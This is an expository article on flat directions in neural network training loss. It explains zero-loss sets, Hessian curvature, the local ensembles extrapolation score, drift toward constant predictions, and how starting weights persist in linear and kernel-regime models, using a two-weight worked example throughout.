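# Flat directions in the training loss and what fixes a neural network's behavior along them

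## What is a flat direction, and how can moving along one change behavior?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine what output the network gives for an input, such as an image or a piece of text. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them until the outputs match the target answers in a set of examples. The training loss measures the remaining mismatch as a single number. A common choice, used in most of the mathematics below, is squared error, which is the difference between output and target, squared and averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

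A flat direction is a direction in weight space along which the training loss hardly changes or doesn't change at all. For a network with N weights, this space has N dimensions, and each point in it is one setting of the weights. The loss is like the height of a landscape over that space. From the point where training ends, the ground rises steeply in some directions and stays level in others.

Large networks have many flat directions, so many different networks fit the same training data equally well. Two networks with identical training loss can still respond differently to an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that the training data did not contain.

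### A network with two weights

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Take a network that receives a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and outputs f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose every training example has the input (2, 1) and the target 2. The training loss is then

L = (2w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

which is zero exactly when 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. That is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. The line is this network's zero-loss set, the set of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, and each point on it is an interpolating solution. Raising w₁ by 1 while lowering w₂ by 2 keeps the network on the line, so the flat direction is (1, −2).

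For the input (2, −1), which never occurred in training, the output is 2w₁ − w₂. Since w₂ = 2 − 2w₁ on the line, this equals 4w₁ − 2, which can be any number depending on w₁.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | −18 | 2 | 38 |

In the training data, x₁ is always twice x₂, so a network that copies x₁ and a network that doubles x₂ give the same outputs. They differ only on inputs where x₁ is not twice x₂. A thousand more copies of the training example would not rule out either network, but a single new example with input (2, −1) and target 2 would leave (1, 0) as the only weights that fit the data.

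*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a nearly identical line, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, to show that the training loss cannot distinguish between solutions once the error is zero. Something else must determine which solution training reaches. One candidate is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some zero-error solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty. Weight decay is a more explicit bias that pulls all weights toward zero at every training step.

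The trained network may also depend on its starting weights, and the degree to which it does is called initialization memory. This depends largely on how far the weights move during training. In the kernel regime they move so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point, while in the rich regime the network's internal features change substantially. For language models, the last stage of training starts from an already trained network, because developers pretrain on broad text and then fine-tune. Narrow fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model on data from one small domain.

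### Counting the free directions

The two-weight example had one constraint and one free direction. In general, N weights under k independent constraints leave N − k directions free. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains this geometrically. Without training data, every point in weight space is acceptable. Requiring one particular output on one training input restricts the acceptable points to a surface with one dimension fewer, and each further example removes at most one more dimension. These surfaces are flat in a linear model but curved in a neural network, so for a neural network the count holds near a given point and not across the whole weight space.

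Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a network with N weights and k training examples, the set of weights with zero loss is a smooth surface of dimension N − k, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the training targets. The proof treats the errors on the k examples as a list of k numbers that depends smoothly on the weights, and the loss is zero where all k numbers are zero. If the errors respond to the weights in independent ways there, the result follows from standard calculus. If they don't, an arbitrarily small change to the targets ensures that they do. The surface can be empty, since a badly designed network may be unable to fit the data, but a last hidden layer with at least k units guarantees a perfect fit for a suitable smooth activation function. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives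 the dimension as N − bk for networks with b outputs per example.

N − k is a minimum, because constraints can repeat one another, as the thousand copies of (2, 1) did. Hebbar attributes much of the repetition in real networks to discarded information. If an early layer maps two training inputs to the same internal values, the later layers receive identical input for both, so the two examples constrain those layers in the same way. In Hebbar's experiments on networks with about 20 weights and four data points, the dimension of a zero-loss surface was a poor predictor of which solution training found. This result did not support the post's plausible suggestion that training should favor surfaces of higher dimension because it should reach them from a larger region of weight space.

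### Curvature at a perfect fit

Researchers can't plot the zero-loss set of a network with a million weights, so they study the curvature of the loss using the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. For the two-weight network, the Hessian has rows (8, 4) and (4, 2). Its eigenvalue is 10 along (2, 1), where the loss rises steeply, and 0 along (1, −2).

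The zero is no accident. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the network's output on training input i, so that a small step v in weight space changes that output by gᵢ·v, to first order. Differentiating the squared error twice gives two terms. One involves only products of the gradients. The other carries the remaining error on each example as a factor, so it vanishes when the fit is perfect. What is left, for k training examples, is

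curvature along v = (2/k) · [(g₁·v)² + … + (gₖ·v)²]

At a perfect fit under squared-error loss, the curvature along a direction is proportional to the sum of the squared first-order changes in the training outputs, so it is zero exactly when none of those outputs changes to first order. In a linear model, the directions of zero curvature form the null space, and moving any distance along them leaves every training output unchanged.

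Hebbar first stated the result for any local minimum but granted in the comments that only a perfect fit guarantees it. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note a related problem in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a network still makes errors, two weight settings can have equal loss but give different outputs on the training inputs. For example, a classifier that gets 90 out of 100 images right might swap one set of ten mistakes for another without changing its loss. To avoid this problem, they use a "behavioral loss", which compares a network's outputs on the training data with those of the original network instead of with the labels.

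Weights can also have less freedom to move than zero curvature suggests. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, yet zero is its only minimum. The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero along both axes. Its Hessian is zero at the origin, but any step off the axes raises the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues list both cases as reasons to use the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights around a solution shrinks as the tolerated loss falls.

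### Which flat directions matter for behavior

Moving along many flat directions doesn't change a network's behavior. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example, f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling w₂ and halving w₁ leaves the output the same for every input. This kind of direction is called a symmetry. Language models also have symmetries, because two of the weight matrices in an attention head, the component that moves information between words, affect the output only through their product.

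The direction (1, −2) in the two-weight network is different, because moving along it changes the output on the input (2, −1). Roy and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the set of neural networks that a smooth path connects to a trained one without changing any output on the training inputs. If even one network in this set gives a different output from the trained one on some new input, then the outputs of networks sampled at random from the set have positive variance on that input.

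Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, collected such networks. Their method treats a trained network as a particle resting in a valley of the loss, gives it a random push, and lets gravity and friction bring it to rest at another minimum. For a small network fitted to seven points, the resulting curves all pass through those points but diverge elsewhere. They also drew 100 samples from an image classifier with about 44,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits. The samples reached about 95% accuracy on unseen digits, and their joint uncertainty separated digits from Japanese characters with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the zero-loss set contains networks that disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but because the method is designed to find varied networks, it gives no evidence about how often ordinary training ends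 at any particular one.

Flatness is always relative to a data set. A direction that is flat on the training data may be steep on data the network receives later, in which case moving along it changes the network's behavior on that data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses this fact to search for weight directions that are necessary on some inputs but not on others.

Some directions are only nearly flat. Suppose half the training examples in the two-weight problem have the input (2, 0.9) instead of (2, 1), still with target 2. Now only the weights (1, 0) fit perfectly, but the curvature along (1, −2) is just 0.008, compared with about 9.8 along (2, 1). The network with weights (0, 2), which doubles x₂, has a loss of only 0.02, yet it outputs −2 on (2, −1), where the perfect solution outputs 2. Directions of high curvature, which the data fix quickly, are called stiff, and directions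 of very low curvature, which the data fix slowly, are called sloppy.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, give a partial count of each sort of flat direction. They trained a ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The 50,000 training images, with nine independent outputs each, impose 450,000 constraints. There are more constraints than weights, but they overlap so heavily that they still leave free directions. To count these, Kühn and Rosenow copied the trained weights into a linear model without the ReLUs and ignored the ways in which the training images hardly vary. Only 900 directions in that model have substantial curvature. Another 383,232 are symmetries that change no output on any input, and the remaining 26,748 change the output only for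 inputs that vary in the ways the training images hardly do.

In the linear model, about one flat direction in fifteen can affect behavior, which is still a large number of directions. The ReLU network is harder to interpret. Putting the ReLUs back weakly breaks most of the symmetries, so the flat directions gain a little curvature and moving along them changes the function somewhat. Kühn and Rosenow measured curvature on the training data but did not test how moving along these directions changes the network's outputs on unfamiliar images.

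There is no natural cutoff for "nearly flat". Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is about c⁴. (The paper gives about c^(1/4), which looks like a mistake.) If we tolerate losses well above c⁴, the w⁴ term determines the valley's shape, and the curvature from c²w² matters only if we require a closer fit.

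### Different outputs and different goals

Much of the interest in flat directions comes from the worry that a system might look right in training but turn out to pursue a different goal. Here, a learned goal is the objective that best predicts what a trained system does when objectives that agreed in training no longer agree. This definition does not imply that the system has desires or inner experience. It also allows the goal to be more or less random relative to training-loss complexity, which is how complex a solution must be, by a stated measure, to reach a given loss on the training distribution.

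Two networks can produce different outputs without having different goals. A delivery robot might be trained only in buildings where the charging dock is beside a red door, a set-up much like those in experiments on goal misgeneralization. Someone then moves the dock. One trained network drives to the dock and another drives to the red door, and both do so even when furniture blocks the usual route, so they have learned different goals. A third spins in the corridor. It is best described as broken, because no objective predicts its movements well. A fourth has the same goal as the first but reaches the dock by another hallway, with different motor commands at nearly every step.

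The two-weight network is too simple to have a goal in any useful sense, but it shows how the output can vary while the action stays the same. Suppose a machine turns right when f is positive and left when f is negative. On the input (2, −1), the machine turns right for every interpolating solution with w₁ above one half, although the output can be anything from just above zero to arbitrarily large. The action changes only where w₁ crosses one half.

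## How can one tell whether training has left a behavior open?

In the two-weight network, the formula 4w₁ − 2 shows that the training data leave the output on (2, −1) open. Large networks have no such formula. One could train the same network many times and check whether the copies disagree on a new input, but each copy requires a full training run. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) proposed a test that needs only one trained network in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*. It estimates how much an output would vary if the weights moved at random along the flat directions around their trained values.

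### The local ensembles score

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the m leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are the directions in which the training loss curves most. The user chooses m, and every direction perpendicular to these m counts as flat.
2. Take a new input and compute the gradient of the network's output on it with respect to the weights.
3. Subtract the gradient's components along the m eigenvectors.
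4. Measure the length of what remains. This length is the score.

A score of zero means that small movements along the flat directions do not change the output, to first order. Madras and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to the output's standard deviation under small random steps in those directions, if the output responds linearly to the steps.

In the two-weight network, the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the input (x₁, x₂), and the only leading eigenvector points along (2, 1). For the input (2, −1), step 3 subtracts (1.2, 0.6) and leaves (0.8, −1.6), which has length 1.79. For the input (6, 3), nothing remains and the score is zero. Training didn't include (6, 3) either, but every interpolating solution outputs 6 on it. Because (6, 3) is farther from the training input than (2, −1) is, a test based on distance would wrongly flag (6, 3) instead of (2, −1).

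Symmetries don't inflate the score, because the gradient of an output has no component along them.

### How well the score works

Madras and colleagues compared the score with the more compute-intensive alternative on four small data sets, including wine measurements and house prices. For each, they trained twenty networks that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between the score and the spread of the networks' outputs was 0.87 on the wine data, 0.76 on two other sets and 0.50 on the noisiest.

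They then set up a problem close to the two-weight one. They added features that were each a mixture of two existing features, so a network could rely on either the mixture or the two features it came from. In some of the test inputs, they broke the link between the mixture and those two features. The score picked out these inputs better than three measures of distance to the nearest familiar example did.

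The results on photographs were much weaker. The training set contained only celebrity portraits in which two attributes went together, such as men with glasses and women without. The classifiers mislabeled 90% to 98% of portraits that broke this pattern, depending on the pair of attributes. A version of the score that uses the gradient of the loss separated these portraits from the others with values of 0.77 and 0.68 (0.5 is guessing) when the label was sex, but only 0.45 and 0.46 when the label was attractiveness. The earlier version, which uses the gradient of the output, ranged from 0.36 to 0.58. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the networks had not settled close enough to a minimum. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging, because a system might learn the wrong goal precisely when two attributes coincide in training.

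In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) got a clearer result on an easier task. They trained a network with about a thousand weights to recognize phases of a quantum system, then scrambled some of the test inputs. Every scrambled input received a raised score, while a simpler check based on the network's loss missed some of them.

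### What the score can miss

The user has to decide where "flat" begins. Suppose again that half the training examples have the input (2, 0.9) instead of (2, 1). With m = 1, the score on (2, −1) is still about 1.8, but with m = 2 it is zero. The right choice depends on whether a loss of 0.02 counts as fitting the data. Dawid and colleagues used the smallest m at which the scores stopped changing, which was 12. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025), which applies the score to small neural networks and quantum circuits, recommends placing the cutoff at a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, but not every network has one.

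Memory is another constraint, because each eigenvector has one entry per weight. The portrait classifiers had 1.37 million weights, so the 3,000 eigenvectors computed for each one came to about four billion numbers. For a language model with seven billion weights, ten eigenvectors would take 70 billion numbers. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, store compressed versions of the vectors, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. They report that this beats existing methods when memory is scarce.

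*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's internal mechanisms to predict whether its answers will be correct after an irrelevant change in the prompt, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. Whether an answer is correct is a different question from whether training left it open, because a model can be wrong about something that its training data settled firmly.

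The score's most basic limit is that it covers only the neighborhood of one trained network, so a low score doesn't rule out a distant interpolating solution that behaves differently. Madras and colleagues accept this and say that their method can't fully replace training several networks, which may end in separate valleys of the loss.

Networks that agree can all be wrong. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that what the data determine depends on which functions one considers. In their example, the data came from an exact mathematical rule. A model restricted to rules of the right form could work out 56.3% of the distant test cases from the training data alone, while ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on those cases. This is one artificial example, but the point is general. A low score means that nearby networks of the same design give similar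 outputs, which is not evidence that the output is right.

### Networks built to fail

To see how badly a network can behave while still fitting its training data, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" the loss with a term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images from the same source as the training data. An image network trained this way on photographs of house numbers classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 28.2% of the test images. Ordinary training from the same starting weights also reached 100% on the training images, and 97.1% on the test images.

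This proves that the zero-loss set contains networks that fail even on familiar kinds of input, but not that ordinary training ever reaches them. Huang and colleagues had to use extra labeled images to push the network toward wrong answers. When they trained from the same starting weights without those images, they got a good solution.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that bad solutions sit in much smaller basins. They measured how far the weights could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss passed 0.1, and estimated that the basins around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, roughly the size of one of their networks, a 9% larger radius produces that ratio. But the argument relies on treating training as something like a random search, which gradient descent is not. They also acknowledge that volume depends on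 how one scales the weights.

Training can reach a bad solution even when the loss is not poisoned, if it starts from bad weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained networks on randomly assigned labels and then switched to the correct ones, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, one such network fitted all the correct training labels but reached only 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% from a random start. After the switch, its weights moved a distance of only about a fifth of their final norm, apparently just enough to correct its answers on the training images.

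The damage largely disappeared under more typical training. With weight decay and randomly cropped and flipped images, training from the bad start gave 94.2% and training from the random start gave 94.7%. So an ordinary optimizer can reach the bad solutions, but only from an unusual starting point and without common safeguards.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tests an extreme case by starting training at a solution with zero loss but only 48% test accuracy. Plain SGD would stay there because no training example has an error left to correct. Adding random noise to the labels moved the network away from that solution, and it ended within 1% of the accuracy of normal training.

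### Drift toward a constant

Trained networks often behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs, even when the training loss allows almost any output there. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that outputs tend to drift toward the best constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. This is the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error, it is the average target. For a standard classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

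Kang and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight data sets with three losses. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the networks had learned from photographs, and skin images from another country. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the networks' outputs were, on average, to the constant output that gives the lowest training loss.

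The evidence is weaker for text than for images. It comes from a single collection of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are probably less confident on misclassified reviews anyway, so this selection would make the drift look stronger.

A layer multiplies the incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a set of numbers that is the same for every input. In the proposed mechanism, trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along them. The features of an unfamiliar input often lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and eventually the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues computed the output that the late layers would give from the biases alone and found it was close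 to the best constant.

They also proved a version of the shrinkage for deep ReLU networks without biases, trained on a two-class problem with infinitesimally small steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, each weight matrix comes close to responding to a single direction, and features with almost no component along that direction produce almost no output. If the network has one bias, in the final layer, that bias approximates the best constant output when the training examples nearest the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Neither result shows that practical networks must behave this way.

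Kang and colleagues found exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, produced larger features and pushed the outputs away from the constant. When a network estimated age from faces, its estimates drifted toward the constant if the images were blurred but rose if they contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues guess that the network treated the speckles as wrinkles.

Extremely large inputs are a different case. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network is linear in its outermost regions, so its output can keep growing as an input moves farther in one direction. This is compatible with the drift, because a sketch has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement, so its features can shrink, while an input a thousand times larger than usual can produce very large features.

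We also learn little from the drift about a robot whose charging dock has moved away from the red door. The dock and the door are both familiar and only their arrangement is new, so we have no particular reason to expect the features to shrink. The robot may head confidently for the dock or the door.

### When a constant output is a safe default

A constant output is harmless only if it leads to a harmless action. Kang and colleagues show this with an image classifier that can name one of ten classes or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. If a network learns to predict the points for each option, its best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved toward these values and the classifier abstained more often.

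A standard classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained. Abstaining was never the correct label in its training data, so drifting toward the average label could not make it abstain. The same drift could be dangerous in medical screening. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, a network that drifts toward the average label on an unreadable scan will output a 95% probability that the patient is healthy. This is arguably worse than an erratic output, because nobody would notice anything wrong.

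Language models show a similar pattern, but the default comes from a narrower set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, on question answering. They called a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. On unfamiliar test questions, the fine-tuned model tended toward the answers it had been trained to give to unfamiliar questions. When those training answers were half B and half C in a multiple-choice task, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C, although the training answers to familiar questions were spread equally over A to D.

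They could also train the model to answer "I don't know" by using that answer as the label for unfamiliar training questions. The model then gave this answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions did not have this effect.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of target answers, gave a similar result. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing at random among four options scored −1.75 points on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained on them when abstaining had no penalty.

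## What does the starting point fix in linear and kernel models?

Gradient descent on a linear model never changes the part of the weights that the training data don't determine. That part keeps its random starting value and still affects the model's output on unfamiliar inputs. The same is true of very wide neural networks under some conditions.

### Why training leaves the null space alone

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the output w·x. Suppose the training set has k inputs a₁, …, aₖ, and write eᵢ for the current error on input aᵢ, the output minus the target. The gradient of the squared error is then

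(2/k) · (e₁a₁ + … + eₖaₖ)

The gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights are. The set of all such combinations is the span of the training inputs. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so the total change in the weights lies in this span.

A null-space direction v changes no training output, which means that v·aᵢ = 0 for every training input. It is therefore perpendicular to the span, and no step moves the weights along it. If the loss reaches zero, the result is

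final weights = shortest interpolating solution + null-space part of the starting weights

where "shortest" means closest to the origin. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, sketch a proof of this formula. Reaching zero loss takes small enough steps, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, give a sufficient limit on the step size for linearly independent training inputs.

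Training therefore ends at the interpolating solution nearest the start. Any other interpolating solution differs from the final weights by a null-space vector, which is perpendicular to the line from the start to the final weights, so by Pythagoras it is farther from the start. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves the same result for stochastic gradient descent with small steps, where each step is a multiple of a single training input and so also stays in the span.

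Gradient descent favors small weights only from certain starting points, a condition that the common summary leaves out. *Fit without fear* (2021) proves that training reaches the shortest solution when it starts at the origin or any other point in the span. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows that varying the starting weights produces every interpolating solution.

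### Four starts, four answers

In the two-weight network, the gradient of the loss (2w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is 2(2w₁ + w₂ − 2) times the training input (2, 1), so every step moves the weights along (2, 1) and leaves w₁ − 2w₂ unchanged. With a step size of 0.05, training from (0, 0) goes to (0.4, 0.2), then (0.6, 0.3), then (0.7, 0.35), halving the error each time and approaching (0.8, 0.4). Training from (−1, 1) approaches (0.2, 1.6).

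| Start | w₁ − 2w₂ throughout | End | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 1.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | (0.2, 1.6) | 2 | −1.2 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−2, 1) | −4 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |

All four networks have zero loss, and the last two are the ones that copy x₁ and double x₂. Suppose the output again steers a machine, which turns right when the output is positive and left when it is negative. On the input (2, −1), the network trained from (0, 0) turns the machine right, and the network trained from (−1, 1) turns it left.

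The final output on (2, −1) is 1.2 + 0.8s, where s is the starting value of w₁ − 2w₂. If each starting weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the final output has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.79, and about a quarter of training runs end with the machine turning left. The standard deviation matches this input's local ensembles score because both equal the length of the part of (2, −1) that lies outside the span of the training inputs.

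Smaller starting weights reduce the effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the final output varies by only 0.18 around 1.2 and is practically never negative. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) proves a similar result for models with N weights. If the starting weights have variance 1/N, the resulting variance in the predictions vanishes as N grows, under assumptions that include a limit on how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. But starting weights usually have a larger variance, about one over the width of the layer. For a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, that is about 1/1,000, while 1/N is at most 1/1,000,000 because the layer alone has a million weights.

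### From linear models to wide networks

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, but it changes almost linearly when the weights change only a little. Write θ₀ for the starting weights and g(x) for the gradient of the output on input x, computed at θ₀. Near the start,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

In the kernel regime, this approximation holds throughout training, so the null-space proof still applies with g(x) in place of the input. The weights move only in the span of the gradients g(aᵢ), and training ends at the nearest weights that fit the data.

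The regime takes its name from the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

K(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the two-weight network, g(x) is x, so K is 5 between (2, 1) and itself and 3 between (2, −1) and (2, 1). Raising the output on (2, 1) by one unit therefore raises the output on (2, −1) by 3/5. From the start (−1, 1), the network outputs −1 on (2, 1) and −3 on (2, −1). Training has to raise the output on (2, 1) by 3, which raises the output on (2, −1) by 1.8, to −1.2. We get the same value as in the table without tracking the weights.

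*The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Satpathi and Srikant, 2021) proves that when a ReLU network with one hidden layer is trained on squared-error loss, its weights end close to the nearest solution of the linear approximation. The gap is at most a constant times m^(−1/8) for m hidden units, so halving this bound takes 256 times as many units. The theorem also requires the width to grow with the tenth power of the number of training examples, which no practical network satisfies. Narrower networks may come close too, because these conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

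Oymak and Soltanolkotabi cover a broader class of nonlinear models but prove less about them. Their theorem assumes that the gradients on the training inputs stay well behaved near the starting point. Gradient descent then reaches a perfect fit whose distance from the starting point is at most some factor times the shortest possible distance. The factor depends on how unevenly the training outputs respond to different weight changes.

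A bound on how far training moves the weights can still allow very different behavior. If we knew only that training from (−1, 1) ended at a solution at most twice as far from that point as the nearest one, the final output on (2, −1) could be anything from about −5.4 to 3.0.

### What survives of the initial function

Before any training, a network with random weights already computes some function f₀. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, worked out what happens to it in the kernel regime:

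trained function = zero-start solution + [f₀ − zero-start fit to f₀]

The zero-start solution is the function that training would produce if the network initially output zero on every input. The zero-start fit to f₀ is the function that the same training would produce if the targets were f₀'s values on the training inputs. The bracket is therefore the part of the initial function that training on these points could not correct. It is zero on every training input but usually not elsewhere.

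Training from f₀ has to add a correction equal to the target minus f₀ on each training input. Because the model is linear, the smallest such correction is the zero-start solution for the targets minus the zero-start solution for f₀'s values. Adding f₀ to this correction gives the formula.

The start (−1, 1) gives the initial function −x₁ + x₂, which outputs −1 on (2, 1) and −3 on (2, −1). A zero-start network trained to output −1 on (2, 1) ends at weights (−0.4, −0.2) and outputs −0.6 on (2, −1). The uncorrected part is −3 − (−0.6) = −2.4. Adding the zero-start output of 1.2 gives −1.2 again.

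Zhang and colleagues also prove that a random start increases the average error. If the initial functions average to zero over random starts, the expected squared error is the zero-start error plus the average square of the uncorrected part. Suppose the true rule in the two-weight problem is to copy x₁, so the right output on (2, −1) is 2. The zero start has a squared error of 0.64 on this input. Random starts with standard deviation 1 add 3.2 on average, although some, such as (3, 1), give exactly the right answer. Zhang and colleagues note that a start informed by related tasks could do better than zero.

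Adding training examples shrinks the uncorrected part, but only on inputs where the examples help determine the output. More examples with x₁ = 2x₂ would leave it at −2.4 on (2, −1). Zhang and colleagues expect the uncorrected part to consist mainly of rapid wiggles between training points, because networks tend to fit data with slowly varying functions.

The initial function also persists in very wide networks. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) point out in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* that, under standard initialization, the initial function approaches a random function of fixed typical size as the width grows. They extend the analysis to training that stops early and prove that the initial function slows learning badly. With n training examples and d-dimensional inputs, the squared error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is.

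For d = 10, halving the error would take about 20 times as much data. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it would take roughly 10⁷⁹ times as much. Real networks learn to read digits from tens of thousands of images, so this rate can't describe them well. Chen and colleagues also conclude that kernel theory leaves out something important about why networks generalize.

### Removing the initial function

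Zhang and colleagues propose a way to start from zero output without setting the weights to zero. Very small weights would also give a small output, but they make training extremely slow and can take the network out of the kernel regime. Their method, antisymmetrical initialization, uses two copies of the network with the same random starting weights and takes the difference of their outputs:

f(x) = (1/√2)·h(x, θ) − (1/√2)·h(x, θ′), with θ = θ′ at the start

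The difference between the two copies' outputs is initially zero on every input. Training then updates both copies, and they move apart because their outputs have opposite signs in the difference. The factor 1/√2 keeps the kernel the same, since each copy contributes half of the original kernel.

When both copies of the two-weight network start at (−1, 1), the method gives a final output of 1.2 on (2, −1), the same as training from (0, 0). Each copy still has its null-space part, but these parts cancel in the difference. The result therefore doesn't depend on the random draw, but it isn't necessarily correct. The output 1.2 matches neither copying x₁ nor doubling x₂.

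Chizat and Bach's earlier "doubling trick" duplicates only the last hidden layer and gives the copied units opposite output weights. This also cancels the initial output, but Zhang and colleagues show that it doubles the last two layers' contributions to the kernel and removes those of all earlier layers. A simpler option is to subtract the network's initial predictions from its later ones. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this "centering" can speed up training and improve performance, though it had little effect on one type of convolutional network.

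Theoretical work now commonly starts networks from zero output. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) does this and calls it a popular trick. So some theorems about wide networks assume that the initial output is zero, which isn't true of most networks trained in practice.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on very wide networks:

- **Choice of loss.** They fitted four points from the curve sin(4x) twice from the same start, once with squared errors and once with fourth powers. The two trained networks gave nearly identical outputs on 500 test points. The theory predicts this, because the nearest solution does not depend on which loss of this kind drives the training.
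- **The decomposition.** They fitted ten points from the same curve with a network that had two hidden layers of 5,000 units. The ordinary network fluctuated between the points, and the formula predicted its output accurately. The antisymmetrical version gave a flatter curve.
- **House prices.** With one hidden layer of 100,000 units and 400 training examples from Boston, the formula again predicted the ordinary network's outputs on test data. The antisymmetrical network gave clearly different predictions and had a much smaller test error.

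On the ten-point problem, the antisymmetrical network also trained much faster than an ordinary network of the same doubled size, so the extra weights don't explain the speed. The last two experiments confirm the formula, but they exaggerate how much an ordinary starting point matters, because their starting weights were ten and five times the usual scale. In a network with three layers of weights, a tenfold increase makes the initial output roughly a thousand times larger.

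Chen and colleagues used standard starting weights on artificial problems with 5 and 10 input variables. Averaged over 20 trials, the error fell faster with more data when the initial output was zero.

Outside the kernel regime, Zhang and colleagues trained a more typical network on handwritten digits. It had four hidden layers of 400 units and used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with the Adam optimizer. The antisymmetrical version passed 90% accuracy on both training and test images after one pass through the data, and it trained faster and generalized better than the original. However, the original network was half the size, and none of the theorems cover this case. Zhang and colleagues add that the advantage is largest early in training, because the error from the initial function shrinks during training. They tested on ordinary digits, so the experiment does not measure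 how much of the initial function survives on out-of-distribution inputs.

### Where the assumptions fail

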